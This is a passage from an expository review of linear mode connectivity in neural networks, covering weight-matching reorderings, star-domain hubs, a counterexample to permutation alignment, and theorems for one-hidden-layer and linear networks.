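Even strong connectivity would not make the low-loss region convex, because it means low loss only on the lines between trained networks, not on the lines between points on those lines. Three networks could form a triangle with low loss along its edges and high loss at its centre, the average of the three. In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues write that strong connectivity would imply a convex landscape after reordering, but they explain in an appendix why this does not follow.

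### One reordering for a whole training run

The evidence for simultaneous connectivity is fairly good. Sharma and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16s on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations, with layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. They reordered neurons to match the two networks at the end of training, then applied the same reordering to earlier checkpoints. The error barrier between the trained networks was around 70 points without reordering, but with it the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. They found similar patterns for ResNet-20s four times the standard width and on other image datasets.

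They call such networks "essentially" linearly connected, meaning only that reordering greatly lowers the barrier. A barrier of 3 to 8 points would exceed the 2-point limit in Frankle and colleagues' test.

A reordering found at the end of training also works early in training, but weight matching could not find a good one early on. For the VGG-16s, it failed until about epoch 80. The reorderings it found early brought the two networks' weights closer together than the final reordering did but gave higher barriers, so distance between weights is evidently a poor guide at that stage. The order of units settled sooner in layers near the input than in later layers.

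The same reordering also works for neighbouring networks. As in instability analysis, Sharma and colleagues split copies from each of two runs and trained them with different data orders. Copies of one network stayed connected to each other if they split after about five epochs. When the copies split this late, the reordering found for the two original networks also aligned their copies, although the matching algorithm had not used them. A good reordering therefore seems to align two basins, not just two points.

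In two further experiments with VGG-16, networks that were stable from initialisation were harder to align than networks that were not. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no warmup, runs from the same initial weights ended up connected, but neither weight matching nor activation matching could connect runs from different initial weights. With a peak learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, runs from the same initial weights had a barrier between them, yet activation matching aligned independent runs throughout training. The failure in the first experiment may be due to the matching algorithms, but the second shows that independent networks can be aligned without being stable at initialisation.

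### One reordering for a sequence of pruned networks

Sharma and colleagues also ran iterative magnitude pruning on two independently trained networks and compared the results round by round. The reordering that aligned the unpruned networks also aligned their pruned versions. It gave lower barriers than weight matching applied directly to the pruned networks, so in this case weight matching failed to find the better reordering.

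They then tested whether a pruning mask found for network A would work for network B. They reordered B to match A, rewound B's weights to an early epoch, applied A's mask and trained again. B reached full accuracy with masks from up to 12 rounds of pruning, after which about 7% of the weights remain. Without the reordering, A's masks failed at every sparsity. For comparison, they also removed B's own smallest weights in a single step, and B stopped reaching full accuracy at a lower sparsity than it did with the reordering and A's masks.

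This is stronger evidence of a real correspondence between units than a low barrier alone. A mask is useful only if it keeps the right connections, and A's mask probably couldn't do this for B unless the matched units played similar roles in both networks.

### Three or more networks at once

To test the strong claim, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, aligned A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, this barrier fell as the networks got wider. They present this as the first evidence that strong connectivity may be possible, and conjecture that it holds when networks are wide enough.

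The barrier was still much higher than when A and B were aligned directly, so aligning each of them with C did not put them in the same basin. The direct and indirect alignments also matched most units differently, and their agreement did not improve with width. Although the barrier fell, there was no sign that the algorithms were converging on a common arrangement.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) suggests another reason why the barrier falls as networks get wider. In its experiments, averaging very wide networks trained with strong weight decay lost little accuracy, even without reordering their units. If this held for every pair of networks, strong connectivity would hold trivially for accuracy, because no units would need reordering. Width may therefore lower the barrier by reducing interference between the networks, without making their units correspond.

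The result also depends on the matching method. In the three-network comparison by Ito and colleagues, weight matching did better than a direct search for a low midpoint loss, and accuracy also varied less across the plane through the three networks. This does not conflict with the results of Sharma and colleagues, who compared indirect with direct alignment, because weight matching can be the better of two methods for three networks and still fall short of the best possible alignment for two networks.

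*Git Re-Basin* also gives an algorithm for aligning many networks jointly. It takes one network at a time, reorders its hidden units to match the average of all the others, and repeats until nothing changes. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five fully connected MNIST networks this way, training accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.5%. They also merged 32 networks, each trained on a random half of MNIST. The merged network's confidence matched its accuracy about as well as an ensemble of all 32 did.

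These averages lie at the centre of all the networks, so they are a stronger test than a line between any two of them. They are the clearest evidence of a shared low-loss region, but they cover only small networks on a very easy dataset.

### A hub instead of a common region

Even if most pairs of ordinary-width networks cannot be connected, one network might still connect to all the others. In *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024) conjecture that such a network exists. A set is a star domain if it contains a point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Every point in a convex set has this property, but in a five-pointed star the centre has it and the tips do not.

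In this version of the conjecture, the units of each ordinary network may be reordered to match the hub, which is called a star model. The claim is weaker than weak connectivity, under which every network would already be a hub. It is stronger than ordinary mode connectivity, because the same hub has to connect every pair. Sonthalia and colleagues expect it to hold at widths too small for weak connectivity, but they don't say how much smaller, which makes the conjecture hard to refute.

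Their algorithm, Starlight, trains a hub θ in much the same way that Garipov and colleagues trained the bend in a curve:

1. Train a set of ordinary networks, the sources, from different seeds.
2. At the start of each epoch, use weight matching to reorder every source to match θ.
3. For each batch of data, pick a source θₙ and a mixing value t at random, and compute the loss of (1 − t)θ + tθₙ.
4. Apply the gradient to θ alone, scaled by 1 − t.

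The algorithm trains the hub to connect to its sources, so those connections alone would prove little. In their main experiments, Sonthalia and colleagues therefore used 50 sources and tested whether the hub also connected to five other networks not used in its training. The table gives training losses and the barriers in training loss. DenseNet is another image classifier.

| Network and data | Loss, ordinary network | Loss, hub | Barrier, two ordinary networks | Barrier, hub and new network |
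|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4.63 | 1.73 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.91 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.635 | 6.92 | 3.74 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.95 | 2.79 |

The hub lowered the barrier in every case, by 46% to 80%, and using more sources lowered it further. But no barrier reached zero, and most remained large. The definition requires the hub to be a solution, but in the harder cases it was not a good one. On ImageNet, its training loss was almost twice that of an ordinary network.

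The experiments show that some points in weight space are much better connected than typical trained networks, but they do not establish a star domain, except perhaps approximately for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Because the hub is found by a special search, its existence would not imply that SGD ends up near it.

### Two good networks that no reordering connects

Not every pair of good networks can be connected by reordering. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues construct a counterexample by hand. The task is to classify points (x₁, x₂) in a square, where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. A point is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0, so a quarter of the square is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two rectified linear units, which compute the following:

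| Network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − x₁ and ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) |
| B | ReLU(x₁) and 1 + x₂ | ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) |

Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and passes x₁ along for the second layer to test. (Adding 1 keeps the value from going negative, so the unit does not cut it off.) Network B tests x₁ first and x₂ second. Both networks output

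f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂),

and predict "positive" when f(x) is at least zero, so both classify the square perfectly.

Each hidden layer has two possible orders, which makes four ways to arrange B. If B's first layer keeps its order, its weights are exactly opposite to A's. At the midpoint they cancel, and the average ignores its input and calls every point negative. If B's first layer is swapped, the average computes

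f(x) = −ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which is at least zero on the half of the square where x₁ ≤ x₂. This is true whichever order the second layer has. All four arrangements therefore misclassify a quarter of the square at the midpoint, while both original networks make no errors.

The two networks compute the same function on the square, so they arguably differ by another symmetry, one that moves a computation from one layer to another. Reordering units within layers cannot do this. Ainsworth and colleagues argue that the same construction would work inside larger networks, such as a ResNet in which some layers pass their input through unchanged.

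The example does not refute Entezari and colleagues' conjecture, because the conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to reach. If the conjecture is true, something about training must make such pairs unlikely, but Ainsworth and colleagues do not establish what it is.

### Theorems about networks with one hidden layer

Ferbach and colleagues (2023) proved a version of the weak claim for trained networks. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, they showed that two sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability after reordering their hidden units.

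The proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another with the least total movement. It treats each hidden unit as a point whose coordinates are its weights, so a layer becomes an unordered cloud of points. If two runs draw their clouds from the same distribution, the clouds look more alike as the number of units grows. When both clouds have the same number of points, the way to move one onto the other with the least movement is a one-to-one matching, which is a reordering of the units. For m points spread over d dimensions, with d above 2, the average distance between matched points typically shrinks as m^(−1/d). Halving this distance takes 2^d times as many units, so the guarantee is useful only if training confines the units to a few dimensions.

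A proof that matching brings two networks' weights close together also extends to a third network. If A and B are each within a distance ε of C after reordering, they are within 2ε of each other, so one order per network is enough. Ito and colleagues found that weight matching leaves real networks far apart, so this argument does not apply to them.

Ferbach and colleagues also bounded the width that deeper networks need. Ito and colleagues object that this result assumes the weight vectors of a layer's units are independent, which is unlikely after training.

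Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study a more specific case, in which a "student" network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" of the same type. They show that as the student gets wider, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. For very wide students, the barrier shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/2), where m is the student's width. Unlike the rate from optimal transport, this rate does not get worse as the number of inputs grows.

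A rough count shows why the barrier can rise and then fall. Suppose the teacher has two hidden units. A student with two units generally has to copy both, so two such students differ only in the order and scale of their units. A student with three units has one extra. One student may use it to help copy the teacher's first unit, and another to help copy the second. Every reordering then pairs at least one unit with a unit that copies a different part of the teacher.

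A very wide student has many copies of each teacher unit. If its m units are divided among the teacher units at random, the number of copies of each teacher unit differs between two students by roughly √m. Only about 1 in √m units then can't be matched to a copy of the same teacher unit in the other student, which agrees with the rate in the theorem.

This result assumes that a small network of the same kind could solve the task exactly, which gives both students the same features to learn. For networks trained on real data, it is uncertain whether such a shared set of features exists.

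### Linear networks and the sign of a determinant

In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues describe the whole set of zero-loss solutions for linear networks in which every layer has the same width h and the inputs and targets form invertible h-by-h matrices.

The simplest case has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and has to reproduce its input. The loss is

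L(W₁, W₂) = ‖I − W₂W₁‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The loss is zero exactly when W₂ is the inverse of W₁. Consider two solutions:

| Solution | W₁ | det W₁ |
|---|---|---|
| A | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) | −1 |

In both cases W₂ equals W₁. No zero-loss path of any shape joins A to B, because the determinant of W₁ would have to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and at that point W₁ has no inverse. The solutions therefore form two separate pieces, one for each sign of the determinant.

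Swapping B's hidden units exchanges the rows of W₁, which become (0, −1) and (1, 0). The determinant is now 1, and W₁ is a rotation by 90°. B's second layer becomes the opposite rotation. Gradually rotating W₁ from 0° to 90°, while rotating W₂ by the same angle in the opposite direction, keeps their product equal to I, so this path from A to the permuted B has zero loss.

That path is curved, and the straight line has higher loss. Halfway between A and the swapped B, the product W₂W₁ is ½I, so the loss is ½. Without the swap, the loss at the midpoint is 1. Two hidden units have only two orders, so no reordering brings the straight-line barrier below ½, even though a curve fully connects the two solutions after reordering.

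With l layers of weights, the determinants of the first l − 1 layers can each have either sign, so the solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, whatever the width. Zhao and colleagues prove that reordering units can bring any two solutions into the same piece when each layer has at least two units, since a single unit has nothing to swap with. They also show that adding a skip connection can join pieces. In a network with three layers of one unit each, a skip connection that carries the input past the first two layers reduces the number of pieces from four to three.

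The more sharply the zero-loss set bends, the further the straight line between two solutions can be from it. If the solutions are a distance D apart and a short zero-loss curve with curvature at most κ joins them, the line stays within about κD²/8 of the set, as long as κD is small. The barrier is then low if the loss also changes slowly with the weights.

Without such limits, the barrier can be arbitrarily high. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output reproduces its input when w₂w₁ = 1. The solutions (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) lie on the same zero-loss curve, but at the midpoint of the straight line between them, w₂w₁ is about 25.5 and the loss is about 600. Zhao and colleagues prove that such pairs also exist in a broad class of deeper networks, including ones with leaky rectified linear units before the final layer. In many of these cases, reordering the units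 in the last hidden layer does not help.

These pairs depend on very unequal scaling of neighbouring layers. For solutions that differ only in this scaling, limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD may reach only a small part of the zero-loss set, which would fit SGD's tendency towards balanced layers.
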